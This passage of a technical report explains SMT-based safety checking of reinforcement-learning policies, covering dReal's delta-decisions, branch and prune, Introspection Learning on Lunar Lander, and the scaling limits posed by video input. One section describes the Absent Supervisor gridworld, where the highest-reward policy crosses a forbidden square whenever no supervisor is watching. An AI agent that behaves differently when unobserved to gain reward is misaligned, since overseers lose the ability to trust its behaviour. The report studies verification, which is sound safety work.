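# SMT-based safety checking of reinforcement-learning policies, from a few state variables to video

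## Policies, safety constraints and SMT queries

SMT-based safety checking is a method for proving that a trained control program never chooses a forbidden action in a given range of situations. The program is trained by reinforcement learning, which means it learns to act by trial and error from a numerical reward. Trial runs can reveal a forbidden action, but they cannot prove that none will occur, because a car, for example, can be in infinitely many situations and any test covers finitely many. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether a logical formula over numbers can be made true, and it can check a whole range of situations at once. The method suits small programs that receive a handful of measurements, but many of the machines people want to check steer by camera, which supplies thousands of numbers at a time.

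### What a policy receives

Reinforcement learning produces a policy, a function that maps an agent's observations to actions. The policies discussed here are neural networks, chains of layers that each multiply their inputs by weights, add constants and apply a simple nonlinear function. The weights stay fixed after training, so the policy is a long but ordinary mathematical expression, and one can prove properties of it.

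The state is the few physical quantities that describe the system. For a car approaching a parked lorry, distance and speed are enough. In the Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander*, a simulated spacecraft that researchers often use for practice, the state is eight numbers: two for position, two for velocity, one for the angle, one for the rate of turn, and one for each of the two legs to record whether it touches the ground. The policy receives this state directly and has four possible actions: doing nothing or firing one of three engines.

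A frame is one camera image, which the policy receives as a list of pixel values. It contains more numbers than a state but leaves out some information. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained networks to play video games from screen images, without access to the game's internal state. A single image shows where a ball is but not which way it is moving, so they gave the network the last four frames, each reduced to 84 by 84 pixels, for a total of 28,224 numbers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a network can infer approximate velocity from such a stack.

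Some policies receive both state variables and images. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) analyses an emergency-braking system whose state is distance and speed. The policy receives the speed as a number but has to get the distance from a 32-by-32 image. Its input therefore contains 1,025 numbers if the image is greyscale and 3,073 if it is in colour, while the state contains only two.

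The literature often blurs the difference between a state and an observation. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introduction to reinforcement learning, warns that the usual notation writes the symbol for the state where the policy receives only an observation of it. This matters for safety checking because people write constraints on the state ("do not coast when the lorry is close"), while the policy computes its action from whatever list of numbers it receives. If that list is the state, the constraints apply directly to the policy's input.

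### From a constraint to a query

Nobody can prove that a network does the whole of its job correctly if nobody can define the job. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, makes this point about recognising cats: there is no mathematical definition of a correct answer to compare the network with. One can still write down particular things that the network must never do. A safety constraint of the simplest kind has two ingredients, a region U of inputs and an action that the policy must not choose there. The query is the formula that describes a breach:

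there is an s in U such that policy(s) = the forbidden action

The formula given to the solver describes a violation of the safety property. In *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) state the property as an implication: if the input lies in one set, the output lies in another. The solver looks for an input that satisfies the negation, meaning one in the first set whose output lies outside the second. If there is none, the property holds for every input in the first set.

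A braking policy small enough to check by hand shows the parts. Let d be the distance in metres to a stationary obstacle and v the speed in metres per second. The policy computes

h = max(0, 3v − d)

and brakes if h is at least 5; otherwise it coasts. This is a neural network with one hidden unit. The function max(0, ·), the rectified linear unit or ReLU, is one of the most common nonlinear functions in real networks. Suppose the constraint is that the car must never coast within 20 metres of the obstacle at a speed between 10 and 15. With ∃ for "there exist" and ∧ for "and", the query reads

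∃ d, v, h: 0 ≤ d ≤ 20 ∧ 10 ≤ v ≤ 15 ∧ h = max(0, 3v − d) ∧ h < 5

The two ranges define the region U, the equation encodes the policy, and the last inequality describes the forbidden action. A larger policy adds an equation for every unit, but the query keeps the same form. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) uses a similar form, with an interval for each state variable and an interval for the permitted action. In *Introspection Learning*, Serrano and Warren (2019) use a more general form. They describe a set of state-action pairs and search for a state at which the policy produces a pair in that set.

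The Boolean satisfiability problem is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to a formula's variables makes the whole formula true. SMT extends this problem to formulas whose parts belong to a background theory. For neural networks, the relevant theories are those of the real numbers and the integers, according to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). The solver must either find values that satisfy every condition or show that no such values exist.

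The braking query can be answered with simple arithmetic. Within the region, 3v − d is smallest at the lowest speed and the greatest distance, where it equals 3 × 10 − 20 = 10. So h is never below 10, which contradicts h < 5, and none of the infinitely many pairs of distance and speed in the region satisfies the query. If the region is extended to 30 metres, the query does have a solution, because at d = 30 and v = 10 the policy computes h = 0 and coasts.

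### What each answer licenses

A query has three possible outcomes: Sat, Unsat and Timeout.

Unsat proves that no input in U leads to the forbidden action. The proof applies only to the policy with its current weights, so it does not carry over to a retrained policy. It also does not cover inputs just outside U, and U or the forbidden action may be a poor choice.

Sat means that the solver has found an input in U for which the policy picks the forbidden action, and the solver returns that input. Anyone can confirm the example by running the policy on it once. This check matters with some solvers, including dReal, which Serrano and Warren used, because they can return a spurious Sat. A confirmed Sat shows that the constraint fails somewhere in U, but not how large the failing part is or whether the system will ever be in the state that the solver returned. Serrano and Warren say explicitly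 that they cannot guarantee that it will.

Timeout means that the solver ran out of time, and no conclusion follows from it. It is not even weak evidence of safety, although the solver searched and found nothing.

The meanings of SAT and UNSAT vary across the field. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) uses SAT for a specification that the policy always satisfies and UNSAT for one that it breaks. This report uses the reverse convention, in which Sat means that the policy can break the specification.

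Liu and colleagues call a solver sound if a property holds whenever the solver reports that it does, so a sound solver never declares an unsafe case safe. They call a solver complete if it never answers "unknown" and never reports a violation that does not exist. The two properties are independent. For example, a solver that answered "unknown" to every query would be sound but useless. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines soundness more strictly, requiring counterexamples to be genuine as well as proofs to be valid. A solver that gives spurious Sat answers can therefore be sound under Liu and colleagues' definition but not under the stricter one. For safety claims, Liu and colleagues' definition is the one that matters, because wrongly declaring a policy safe can lead to a crash, whereas a false alarm wastes effort.

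Designers often give up completeness for speed, usually by using an over-approximation, which is a set that contains every possible value and perhaps some impossible ones. Anything proved for the whole set is true of every possible value, so widening the set can't create a false proof. In the 20-metre region of the braking example, h ranges from 10 to 45. If a fast, crude calculation gives a range of 6 to 60, it still proves that the car brakes, because 6 is above 5. If it gives 0 to 60, it can't prove that the car brakes, because the range includes values that mean coasting, even though the policy never produces them in that region.

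### One step and the closed loop

The constraint so far applies to a single decision and forbids the policy from choosing a particular action in certain states. With a braking system, people mostly care that the car does not hit the lorry. This is a closed-loop constraint, which requires that the system never reach certain states. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, use this distinction to divide the field into step-wise and multi-step verification. They warn that a policy can pass a local check at every step and still fail over a long run. The toy policy shows this case and the reverse, in which a policy fails a local check but never reaches an unsafe state.

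To follow the car over time one needs a law of motion. Let the policy decide once a second. In each second the distance shrinks by the speed at the start of that second. Coasting keeps the speed as it is, and braking takes 5 metres per second off it, down to a minimum of zero. A collision is any state with d ≤ 0. Start the car 42 metres away at a speed of 15:

| Second | Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | h | Action |
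|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 | 15 | 3 | coast |
| 1 | 27 | 15 | 18 | brake |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 18 | brake |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 13 | brake |
| 4 | −3 | 0 | | collision |

The policy satisfies the proved constraint throughout, since it never coasts within 20 metres of the obstacle at a speed between 10 and 15. It still hits the obstacle, because its decision at 42 metres, outside U, had already made the collision unavoidable.

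Suppose cars start 60 to 100 metres away at a speed of 10. Each car coasts until it is at most 25 metres away, but still more than 15. After one second of braking, it is more than 5 metres away at a speed of 5. It may coast for one more second if it has room, then it brakes to a halt short of the obstacle. No start in this range leads to a collision, so the closed-loop constraint holds. Yet the constraint with the 30-metre region fails at a state the car can reach, since a car that starts at 60 metres passes through d = 30, v = 10 and coasts there. The constraint forbids coasting at that state, but coasting is harmless because braking a second later is soon enough. In other cases, a one-step constraint may fail only at states that the car never enters. With these starts the speed never exceeds 10, so a Sat at a speed of 14 would be irrelevant to whether the car collides.

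In symbols, the closed loop is

next state = f(state, policy(camera(state)))

where f is the law of motion and "camera" stands for whatever turns the state into the policy's input. In the toy example the camera does nothing and passes on the distance and speed unchanged. Akinwande and colleagues treat policies that receive the state in just this way, as the special case in which the sensor is the identity function.

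The reachable set collects all states that the closed loop can enter from a given set of starting states. Call the starting set R₀. Then one builds the rest a step at a time:

Rₖ₊₁ = { f(s, policy(camera(s))) : s in Rₖ }

The reachable set is the union of R₀, R₁, R₂ and so on. The system is safe exactly when this union contains no forbidden state. In practice the check usually stops after a fixed number of steps, so a proof for 100 steps does not show that the system is safe at step 101.

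With a real camera, the formula must also include the environment. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) models the camera as a function of the state and the environment, which includes the weather, the appearance of the car in front and anything else on the road. One state can therefore produce many frames, which may lead to different actions. A proof has to cover all the successor states that result.

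Exact reachable sets usually take too much computation, so most methods compute over-approximations, which can easily cause false alarms. Suppose cars start between 60 and 100 metres from an obstacle. After eight seconds, a car that started at 63 metres has stopped 3 metres short of the obstacle, while one that started at 96 metres is 16 metres away and still moving at 10 metres per second. A method that stores only a range of distances and a range of speeds must also include a car 3 metres away moving at 10 metres per second, which would crash within a second. No car can reach that state, but the method doesn't record how distance and speed are related, so it cannot certify the system even though it is safe. Cai and colleagues identify this over-approximation error, which builds up from step to step, as a main difficulty in their own setting.

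Serrano and Warren studied only one-step queries about policies that receive the state, and named the analysis of whole trajectories as a next step. Camera input makes even the one-step query harder, because the variable s becomes a list of pixel values and U becomes a set of images, which is hard to describe. They conclude that SMT solving is sufficient when the policy's input space has few dimensions, but that such techniques "face scalability issues on large state-spaces such as those coming from video data", where "state-spaces" means the spaces of inputs to the policy.

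## How dReal answers a query about a small policy

The braking policy above had a single ReLU unit, so one line of arithmetic answered its query. Serrano and Warren's policy for the lunar lander has 64 hidden units, each applying the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), a smooth S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. Nobody knows whether a program could answer every query about such networks correctly. dReal, the solver Serrano and Warren used, avoids this problem by answering a slightly easier question, so some of its Sat answers are false alarms.

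### Sine, tanh and decidability

A class of formulas is decidable if some algorithm can determine, in finite time, whether any given formula in the class is true. Alfred Tarski proved that formulas about real numbers are decidable if they use only addition, multiplication and comparison. A ReLU unit, h = max(0, z), can be expressed with these operations because h equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Queries about ReLU networks are therefore decidable.

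Adding the sine function makes real arithmetic undecidable. Suppose a formula contains the conditions 3 ≤ p ≤ 4 and sin(p) = 0, so that p must be π. The further condition sin(p·n) = 0 then forces n to be a whole number. With conditions like these, one can write a formula that is true exactly when a given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, and no algorithm can decide that for every equation. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) give this encoding as the reason for undecidability in *δ-Decidability over the Reals*. The argument needs n to range over all the whole numbers. They left open whether formulas with sine stay undecidable when every variable has an upper and a lower limit, though they thought it plausible that they do.

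The tanh function never repeats itself, so it offers no such way to pick out the whole numbers. It is made from the exponential function:

tanh(x) = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ) / (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)

In the 1950s Tarski asked whether real arithmetic stays decidable when the exponential function is added, and the question is still open. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, proved that an algorithm for deciding this arithmetic would yield one for deciding all queries about networks with tanh and similar smooth units, and vice versa. They knew of no algorithm that always finishes with a correct answer for such networks. Serrano and Warren write that dReal overcomes the undecidability of real arithmetic with nonlinear functions. That undecidability has been proved for sine but not for tanh, and a proof of Schanuel's conjecture, an unsolved problem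 in number theory, would rule it out for tanh.

### Loosening the formula by δ

Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, proposed to allow solvers a small error in one direction. One chooses a small positive number δ and loosens every condition in the formula by that amount. An equation f(x) = 0 becomes |f(x)| ≤ δ, and an inequality f(x) ≥ c becomes f(x) ≥ c − δ. The result is the δ-weakening of the formula. The ranges of the variables stay as they were. Every solution of the original formula also solves the δ-weakening, but the δ-weakening may have solutions that the original lacks. The solver has to return one of these answers:

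- unsat: the original formula has no solution
- δ-sat: the δ-weakening has a solution

Both can be true of the same formula, and then the solver may return either.

Gao and colleagues proved that for every positive rational δ there is an algorithm that always finishes and returns a correct answer of this kind. Their theorem requires every variable to have a lower and an upper bound. It also requires every function in the formula to be computable, meaning that a program can calculate its value to any desired precision from sufficiently precise inputs. Most common continuous functions are computable, including maximum, sine and the exponential function, and so are their compositions, such as a whole network. A policy query usually meets these conditions because the region U bounds the state variables, and a continuous network produces bounded outputs from bounded inputs.

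The proof uses continuity to calculate, for a bounded region, a distance ε such that moving every variable by less than ε changes each function in the formula by less than δ/4. The algorithm lays a grid of points with spacing ε over the region and calculates every function at every point, with an error below δ/8. If the calculated values at some grid point come within δ/2 of satisfying every condition, the true values come within 5δ/8, so the δ-weakening has a solution and the algorithm returns δ-sat. Otherwise, the calculated values at every grid point miss some condition by at least δ/2, so the true values miss it by at least 3δ/8. Any other point in the region lies within ε of a grid point, so it misses that condition by at least 3δ/8 − δ/4 = δ/8. The original formula therefore has no solution, and the algorithm returns unsat.

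Gao and colleagues showed that the loosened problem is NP-complete for functions that a computer can evaluate quickly, such as polynomials, sine and the exponential function. As with Boolean satisfiability, checking a proposed solution is quick, but every known algorithm can take exponential time to find one in the worst case. The result assumes a fixed limit on how deeply the functions nest, because evaluating a long chain of functions can itself take exponential time. Isac and colleagues cite a similar result that finding a neural network's highest or lowest output to within a set tolerance is NP-complete for both smooth and ReLU units.

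### Branch and prune

The grid serves the proof and would be wasteful in practice. dReal uses a method called branch and prune, which deals with whole intervals at once. A very small policy shows how it works. The policy has one input x between 0 and 1 and two tanh units, its output is tanh(2x) − tanh(x), and it takes the forbidden action whenever the output is at least 0.5. The query is

∃ x in [0, 1]: tanh(2x) − tanh(x) ≥ 0.5

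The true maximum of the output is about 0.300, at x ≈ 0.53, so the correct answer is Unsat. The solver can calculate guaranteed limits on the output without finding this maximum. It uses interval evaluation, which replaces each number in a calculation with a range. For x in [0, 1], tanh(2x) lies between 0 and 0.964, and tanh(x) lies between 0 and 0.762, so their difference is at most 0.964 − 0 = 0.964. This limit is correct but very loose, because the calculation takes x = 1 in the first term and x = 0 in the second, as if each term had its own variable.

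Since 0.964 exceeds 0.5, the solver cannot rule out a solution yet. It splits the interval in half and tries again on each part. On a shorter interval the two occurrences of x can't differ by as much, so the limit is tighter. On an interval [a, b] the upper limit is tanh(2b) − tanh(a), which gives these results:

| Interval for x | Upper limit on the output | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | 0.964 | split |
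| [0, 0.5] | 0.762 | split |
| [0.5, 1] | 0.502 | split |
| [0, 0.25] | 0.462 | discard |
| [0.25, 0.5] | 0.517 | split |
| [0.25, 0.375] | 0.390 | discard |
| [0.375, 0.5] | 0.403 | discard |
| [0.5, 0.75] | 0.443 | discard |
| [0.75, 1] | 0.329 | discard |

The five discarded intervals cover all of [0, 1], and none of them can contain a solution, so dReal returns Unsat. The grid method with δ = 0.001 would need about 4,000 points for the same question, because the output can change as fast as x does and the spacing has to be 0.00025.

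So far the solver has only split intervals and discarded them. It can also prune them, which means using the condition to cut off parts that can't contain a solution. The condition can be rewritten as tanh(2x) ≥ 0.5 + tanh(x). On [0, 1], tanh(x) is at least 0, so tanh(2x) must be at least 0.5, which requires x ≥ 0.274. Since tanh(2x) is at most about 0.964 on this interval, tanh(x) can be at most about 0.964 − 0.5 = 0.464, which requires x ≤ 0.503. Only [0.274, 0.503] is left. On this smaller interval, tanh(x) is at least 0.267, so tanh(2x) must be at least 0.767, which requires x ≥ 0.506. This contradicts x ≤ 0.503, so pruning proves Unsat without splitting.

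With several variables, the intervals form a box, and the solver splits the box along one variable at a time. If the formula has a separate equation for every unit, as in the braking query, pruning can work through the network in both directions. Limits on the state narrow the values of the hidden units and the outputs, and the condition on the outputs narrows the values of the hidden units and the state. For formulas that contain "or", a Boolean solver first chooses which alternatives should hold, and branch and prune then checks that combination. The answer is unsat only if every combination fails.

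Gao and colleagues list three conditions that the pruning step must meet. It must never enlarge a box, or the search might not end. It must never remove a true solution, or the solver could return unsat for a formula that has one. And it must not keep a box that interval evaluation already rules out. Without this last condition, a solver looking for a zero of x² + 1 between −1 and 1 could end up with the single point x = 1 and report it as a solution, although the function equals 2 there. They proved that branch and prune solves the loosened problem correctly if and only if pruning meets all three conditions, provided that the solver keeps splitting until the boxes are small enough for the chosen δ.

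### Why Unsat is a proof and δ-sat may be spurious

If the threshold in the two-unit policy is raised from 0.5 to 0.301 and δ is set to 0.001, the query has no solution, because the policy's maximum output is 0.3003 to four places. The δ-weakened query only requires an output of at least 0.300, which every x between about 0.512 and 0.549 gives. The solver may therefore return δ-sat with, say, x = 0.53. The definition permits this spurious answer, but running the policy at x = 0.53 gives 0.3003, which shows that it is a false alarm. With δ = 0.0005, the weakened threshold is 0.3005, which no output reaches, so the solver must return unsat.

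To prove a theorem, Gao and colleagues recommend starting with any δ and trying a smaller one after each δ-sat answer. This can continue forever in borderline cases. For example, if the query required an output strictly greater than the exact maximum, it would have no solution, but its δ-weakening would have one for every δ. A formula is δ-robust if its answer stays the same under a δ-weakening, and the solver's answer is exact for such formulas. But Gao and colleagues proved that in any undecidable class of formulas, no algorithm can determine which ones are δ-robust.

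According to dReal's documentation, an "unsat" answer guarantees that the formula has no solution, while "δ-sat" comes with a set of solutions that all satisfy a δ-perturbed form of it. The original formula is stricter than this weakened form, so it may have no solution even when the answer is "δ-sat". In the terms of the previous section, the method is sound but not complete. The default tolerance δ is 0.001. In an example from dReal's code repository, the query is whether sin(x) + cos(y) = z has a solution with all three variables between 0 and 10. The program prints a small box in which x lies between 1.2472 and 1.2476, and y and z have similarly narrow ranges.

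The guarantee also depends on the solver, which calculates with rounded numbers. In *Proof Generation from Delta-Decisions*, Gao, Kong and Clarke (2014) call the numerical algorithms error-prone. Their system translates the steps of the search into a logical proof that a separate program checks, so users no longer have to trust the solver itself. They used it to establish many of the nonlinear inequalities in the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres.

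Gao and colleagues argue that a δ-sat answer is useful even when it is spurious, because a system that a tiny disturbance would make unsafe is hardly safe in practice. This argument is persuasive when δ loosens a physical quantity, such as a distance that a sensor measures imperfectly. In a policy query, δ also loosens the equations that define the network's hidden units. For the braking policy with δ = 0.001, h can differ from max(0, 3v − d) by up to 0.001, and h < 5 becomes h < 5.001. Together these allow a false alarm when the true value is at least 5 but below 5.002. In a larger network every hidden unit gets such a tolerance, and later layers multiply the errors by their weights. With a weight of 10, an error of 0.001 in one unit shifts the next sum by 0.01. No physical disturbance corresponds to these errors, since the real network computes its hidden values almost exactly.

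### Introspection Learning

Serrano and Warren used dReal's answers to train a policy as well as to check it. Their algorithm, Introspection Learning, works with any off-policy learning method, which can learn from situations that its current policy did not produce. Such methods keep a replay buffer, a store of past situations with the action taken and the reward received, and train the network on samples from it. Introspection Learning supplements this buffer with situations that dReal has found.

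The designer supplies a list of queries, each describing a set of states and an action that would be bad there, and sets a schedule and a reward level. Training proceeds as usual except at the scheduled episodes, when the algorithm runs every query through the solver if the average reward is still below the set level. If the solver finds a state in which the current policy would choose the bad action, the algorithm adds that state and action to the buffer with a large penalty and marks it as terminal, as if the episode had ended there. This lets the agent learn from the mistake without making it. Unsat, Timeout and spurious Sat answers add nothing to the buffer.

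One could instead put the simulator in the state the solver found, take the bad action, and record the true reward and next state, which would distort the task less than the fixed penalty does. Serrano and Warren chose the penalty because they had in mind applications where gathering experience is dangerous or expensive.

In the lunar-lander experiment, the network took the eight state variables as input and had two hidden layers of 32 tanh units each, which gives 1,476 weights and biases. The network estimated the total future reward for each of the four actions, and the policy took the action with the highest estimate. The query therefore expresses the choice of a given action as three inequalities, one for each alternative. The training method was Double Deep Q Network (DDQN), with a replay buffer that favours situations in which the network's estimates were most wrong.

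Every 100 episodes, the algorithm used dReal to search for states where the craft was more than 0.25 to the left or right of the landing zone's centre and the policy would move it further away. Each query had a five-second limit, and the algorithm gave each state found a reward of −100. It stopped once the average reward over 100 episodes passed a preset level.

Serrano and Warren trained agents with twenty random seeds, with and without the extra examples, for up to 500,000 time steps. The task counts as solved when the average reward over 100 episodes reaches 200. Agents using Introspection Learning solved it after 893 episodes on average, while DDQN alone did not, on average, solve it within the limit.

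The comparison shows that the added examples help, but it doesn't show that they have to come from an SMT solver. Each example also gives the agent information that the designer already had and the baseline never receives, that moving away from the landing zone is bad. Serrano and Warren acknowledge that simulation could also find such states, but argue that generating them analytically saves time. They did not test a version that draws random states from the same regions and penalises the bad choices it finds.

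Serrano and Warren's gridworld experiments suggest that the hint matters a lot. In Cliff Walk, an agent moves across a small grid and must avoid a row of cliff squares. The grid has few enough states to check one by one, so they didn't need a solver. At every time step, they counted the states from which the current policy would step over the edge. Across five seeds, the total count over a training run averaged 112 with the extra examples and 29,501 without them. Training was only slightly faster with the examples, at 208 episodes compared with 229.

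### How many queries came back Unsat

To measure safety, Serrano and Warren saved the networks at four points during each lander run and put queries to dReal again, now with a limit of ten seconds. One set of queries was a subset of those in the training. The other was a different selection. The shares are averages over the twenty runs:

| Queries | Training method | Unsat | Sat | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
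| Also used in training | DDQN alone | 6.3% | 68.1% | 25.6% |
| Also used in training | Introspection Learning | 24.0% | 42.1% | 34.0% |
| Different selection | DDQN alone | 83.3% | 1.4% | 15.3% |
| Different selection | Introspection Learning | 85.3% | 0.6% | 14.2% |

The share of training queries that ended in a proof of safety nearly quadrupled, but about three quarters of the queries still ended without one. The Sat share fell by 26 percentage points, of which about 18 went to proofs of safety and the other 8 to timeouts. Nearly a third of the apparent improvement is therefore queries for which dReal had found a failure and now gives no answer.

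The effect also varied a lot between seeds. The Sat share fell in fourteen of the twenty pairs of runs, stayed the same in three and rose in three. With Introspection Learning, one run reached 79% Unsat, while six had no Unsat answers. The number of queries seems to have been small, since every share reported for a single run is a multiple of 1/24. Serrano and Warren don't report which δ they used or whether the Sat shares leave out spurious answers.

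On the different selection of queries, the share of Unsat results rose by only two percentage points. DDQN alone already had 83% there, so there was less room to improve. Serrano and Warren stress that the improvement depends heavily on which queries the training included.

### Does the penalty change the task?

Adding penalties to a task can change which policy is best. Serrano and Warren prove that under certain assumptions it does not. Let B be the set of forbidden state-action pairs, and call a policy good if it never chooses a pair in B. For any policy π, let Q^π(s, a) be the total reward to expect, with later rewards counting for less, from taking action a in state s and following π from then on. The modified task ends the episode after any pair in B and gives it the reward

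−1 + min over all policies π of Q^π(s, a)

A forbidden action is therefore worth one point less than the worst outcome that could have followed from it in the original task. By the theorem, the original and modified tasks have the same optimal policies if every optimal policy of the original task is already good, an assumption Serrano and Warren call Strong Compatibility.

A good policy never uses a pair in B, so it earns the same reward in both tasks. An optimal policy of the original task is good by assumption. In the modified task, any policy that uses a pair in B does worse than this optimal policy, so no such policy is optimal in that task. The optimal policies of the modified task are therefore the good policies with the highest reward, which are the optimal policies of the original task.

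Cliff Walk satisfies the assumptions because stepping over the edge already ends the episode with a reward of −100. The Absent Supervisor gridworld, which DeepMind designed to test whether agents cheat when nobody is watching, does not satisfy them. The agent loses a point per step and gains 50 at the goal. It also loses 30 points if it crosses an orange square just before the goal, but only when a supervisor is present, which is the case in half of the episodes. The designers want the agent never to cross the square, but the policy that earns the most reward crosses it whenever the supervisor is absent. The optimal policy is therefore not good, and Strong Compatibility fails.

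In this gridworld, the policy trained with Introspection Learning still avoided the orange square when the supervisor was absent, as desired, while the policy trained without it went through the square. Introspection Learning produced this behaviour only because the penalty changed the task. Where Strong Compatibility holds, the penalties can speed up learning and remove mistakes during training, but they don't change the best policy. They change it only where the original reward favours forbidden behaviour, and the theorem doesn't apply there.

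Serrano and Warren don't show that the assumption holds for the lander. It may not hold, because a craft drifting too fast towards the landing zone might have to fire an engine away from the zone to brake. They also used a fixed penalty of −100 instead of the theorem's value, and applied it only to the states the solver found.

### Timeouts, unreachable states and hand-made regions

Between a quarter and a third of the training queries timed out after ten seconds, although the policy had only eight inputs. Timeouts became more frequent with Introspection Learning, plausibly because proving that no violation exists takes more work than finding one. The solver can stop at the first small box that seems to contain a violation, but it must eliminate every box to prove Unsat. Queries about a policy with fewer mistakes would therefore be harder. A longer time limit would probably settle some of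 the queries that timed out, but the number of boxes can multiply with each added input.

The solver may also find states that are irrelevant to the actual flight. Serrano and Warren noticed that agents trained with their method gave more Unsat answers early in training than at the end, even though by the end they were usually very good at landing. They suspect that the networks forgot what they had learned about regions that the policy no longer visits. If so, a high Sat share late in training overstates the danger. Some of the training examples may likewise teach the agent to avoid mistakes in situations that it would never have encountered. Checking whether the policy reaches such states would require following the closed loop. Gao and colleagues' method allows this in principle, because one can write several time steps into a single formula and ask whether the last state is unsafe, but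 the formula needs a copy of the policy and of the law of motion for every step.

Serrano and Warren made the regions by hand, dividing the state space outside the landing zone into boxes and leaving out the ones where no violation was possible. The boxes have to be small enough to yield many different examples. Serrano and Warren call their division ad hoc and describe designing the queries as one of the main engineering challenges of the method. They would like the algorithm to learn suitable regions, but describe this as a hard search problem. Until it can, the proofs cover only the dangers that somebody thought of and could express as limits on position, speed and angle.

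### Other ways to use a verifier's answers

Later work has tied training more closely to verification. In *Reinfier and Reintrainer*, a verifier measures after each round of training how far the policy is from satisfying the chosen properties. The result determines how the next round proceeds, and training continues until the verifier has proved every property. Introspection Learning instead stops its queries when the reward is high enough, whether or not the policy satisfies the constraints.

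Designers can also leave the network as it is and correct its actions, which is known as shielding. A shield is a separate program that inspects each action and replaces a forbidden one before the machine carries it out. Serrano and Warren contrast their approach with earlier systems of a similar kind, in which an optimisation solver restricts the network's output to safe actions. A verifier can reduce the shield's work, because the policy never chooses the forbidden action in regions where the verifier has returned Unsat. The shield only needs to check actions in regions with a Sat or a Timeout. A Timeout leaves a proof incomplete, but the shield can still check the action when the situation arises.

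## Why the same method fails on video frames

Serrano and Warren blamed large input spaces for the trouble they expected on video, but they ran no experiment with images. A problem can be "high-dimensional" in at least five ways, though, and each of them slows a solver for a different reason:

| Quantity | Examples |
|---|---|
| State variables | 8 for the lunar lander, 2 for emergency braking |
| Pixel values per frame | 1,024 for a 32-by-32 grey image, 3,072 in colour |
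| Frames per input | 4 for the Atari policies, or 28,224 pixel values at 84 by 84 |
| Neurons | 64 hidden units in the lander policy |
| Time steps | 1 in all of Serrano and Warren's queries |

Adding a camera can leave the state unchanged, but it enlarges the policy's input and usually the network too. A first layer of 32 units has 256 weights when the input is the lander's eight variables and 903,168 when it is four stacked Atari frames.

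### The splitting argument

The usual explanation is that a solver such as dReal reaches a proof by splitting the ranges of the input variables into boxes, that the number of boxes can multiply with every variable it has to split, and that a frame has thousands of variables. If all of this holds, no computer could finish the search.

*Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, by Genin, Papusha and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), describes a collision-avoidance check on two simulated aircraft that fly towards each other at constant horizontal speed. At every step, each aircraft chooses a vertical acceleration. The intruder tries to hit the other aircraft, which tries to escape with as little change of altitude as possible. The escaping aircraft's policy is a neural network with two hidden layers of 16 units, each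 of which clips its sum to between −1 and 1. To check the policy with Z3, a general-purpose SMT solver, the team divided the space of relative altitude, relative vertical velocity and time until the aircraft meet into 23.2 million cubes.

A grid of about 23.1 million cells over three variables has about 285 divisions per axis if each axis is divided equally. At the same resolution, eight variables would need 285⁸, or about 4 × 10¹⁹, cells, and checking them at a million cells per second would take 1.4 million years. The lander would need only about 2 × 10¹⁵ cells, because its two leg-contact variables have only two values each, but checking those would still take 68 years.

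With images, even the coarsest split produces too many boxes to check. Halving each pixel's range once in a 32-by-32 grey frame gives 2¹⁰²⁴ boxes, a number with 309 digits. For four stacked Atari frames, the number of boxes has 8,497 digits.

But Genin and colleagues first worked out which of the 23.2 million cubes were critical, and had to check only those 185,000, or 0.8%. In a critical state, the aircraft can still escape whatever the intruder does, but only if it chooses a suitable action now. In any other state, either any action will do for the moment or no action guarantees an escape. If the flight starts where escape is still possible, a policy that acts safely in every critical state avoids all collisions. A set of one-step queries can therefore prove a closed-loop property.

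Z3 proved 21,400 of the critical cubes safe and found a counterexample in over 90% of the others. The policy did badly, but Z3 resolved more than 90% of the critical cubes. In a random sample, 9.9% of scenarios visited a critical cube.

The fine grid was also needed mainly for the limits on safe acceleration, not for the network. These limits are nonlinear functions of the state, and Genin and colleagues replaced them with constants in each cube so that Z3 could handle them efficiently. The constants are conservative, so some of the counterexamples may violate only the approximate limits.

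*Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues, 2021) describes the same project. It calls guarantees over a network's continuous input space "too difficult" in general and explains that the demonstration worked by reducing the set of inputs to check. That reduction has no direct counterpart for pixels, because a law of motion describes altitudes and velocities, not brightness values.

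### Inputs and neurons

A query can have thousands of inputs and still be easy to solve. Suppose a policy brakes whenever the average brightness of a 32-by-32 frame exceeds 0.3, and U contains every frame whose pixels all lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The average then lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so the policy brakes on every frame in U. The solver can prove this with one interval evaluation, without splitting any of the 1,024 pixel ranges.

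A network's nonlinear units make queries about it harder to solve. Without them, a query is a linear program, as *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) points out. Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

A solver can split on the ReLUs instead of the inputs. Once it has chosen whether each ReLU passes its sum on or outputs 0, the network is linear and the rest of the query is a linear program. Ten ReLUs therefore give at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 linear programs, whether the input has eight numbers or 28,224. Sälzer and Lange (2022) conclude in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that queries take polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, even if the number of inputs does not.

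Few inputs do help, because they rule out most combinations of modes. With two inputs, each first-layer ReLU switches mode along a straight line, and 32 lines cut the plane into at most 529 pieces. With more inputs, the same 32 ReLUs can create many more pieces:

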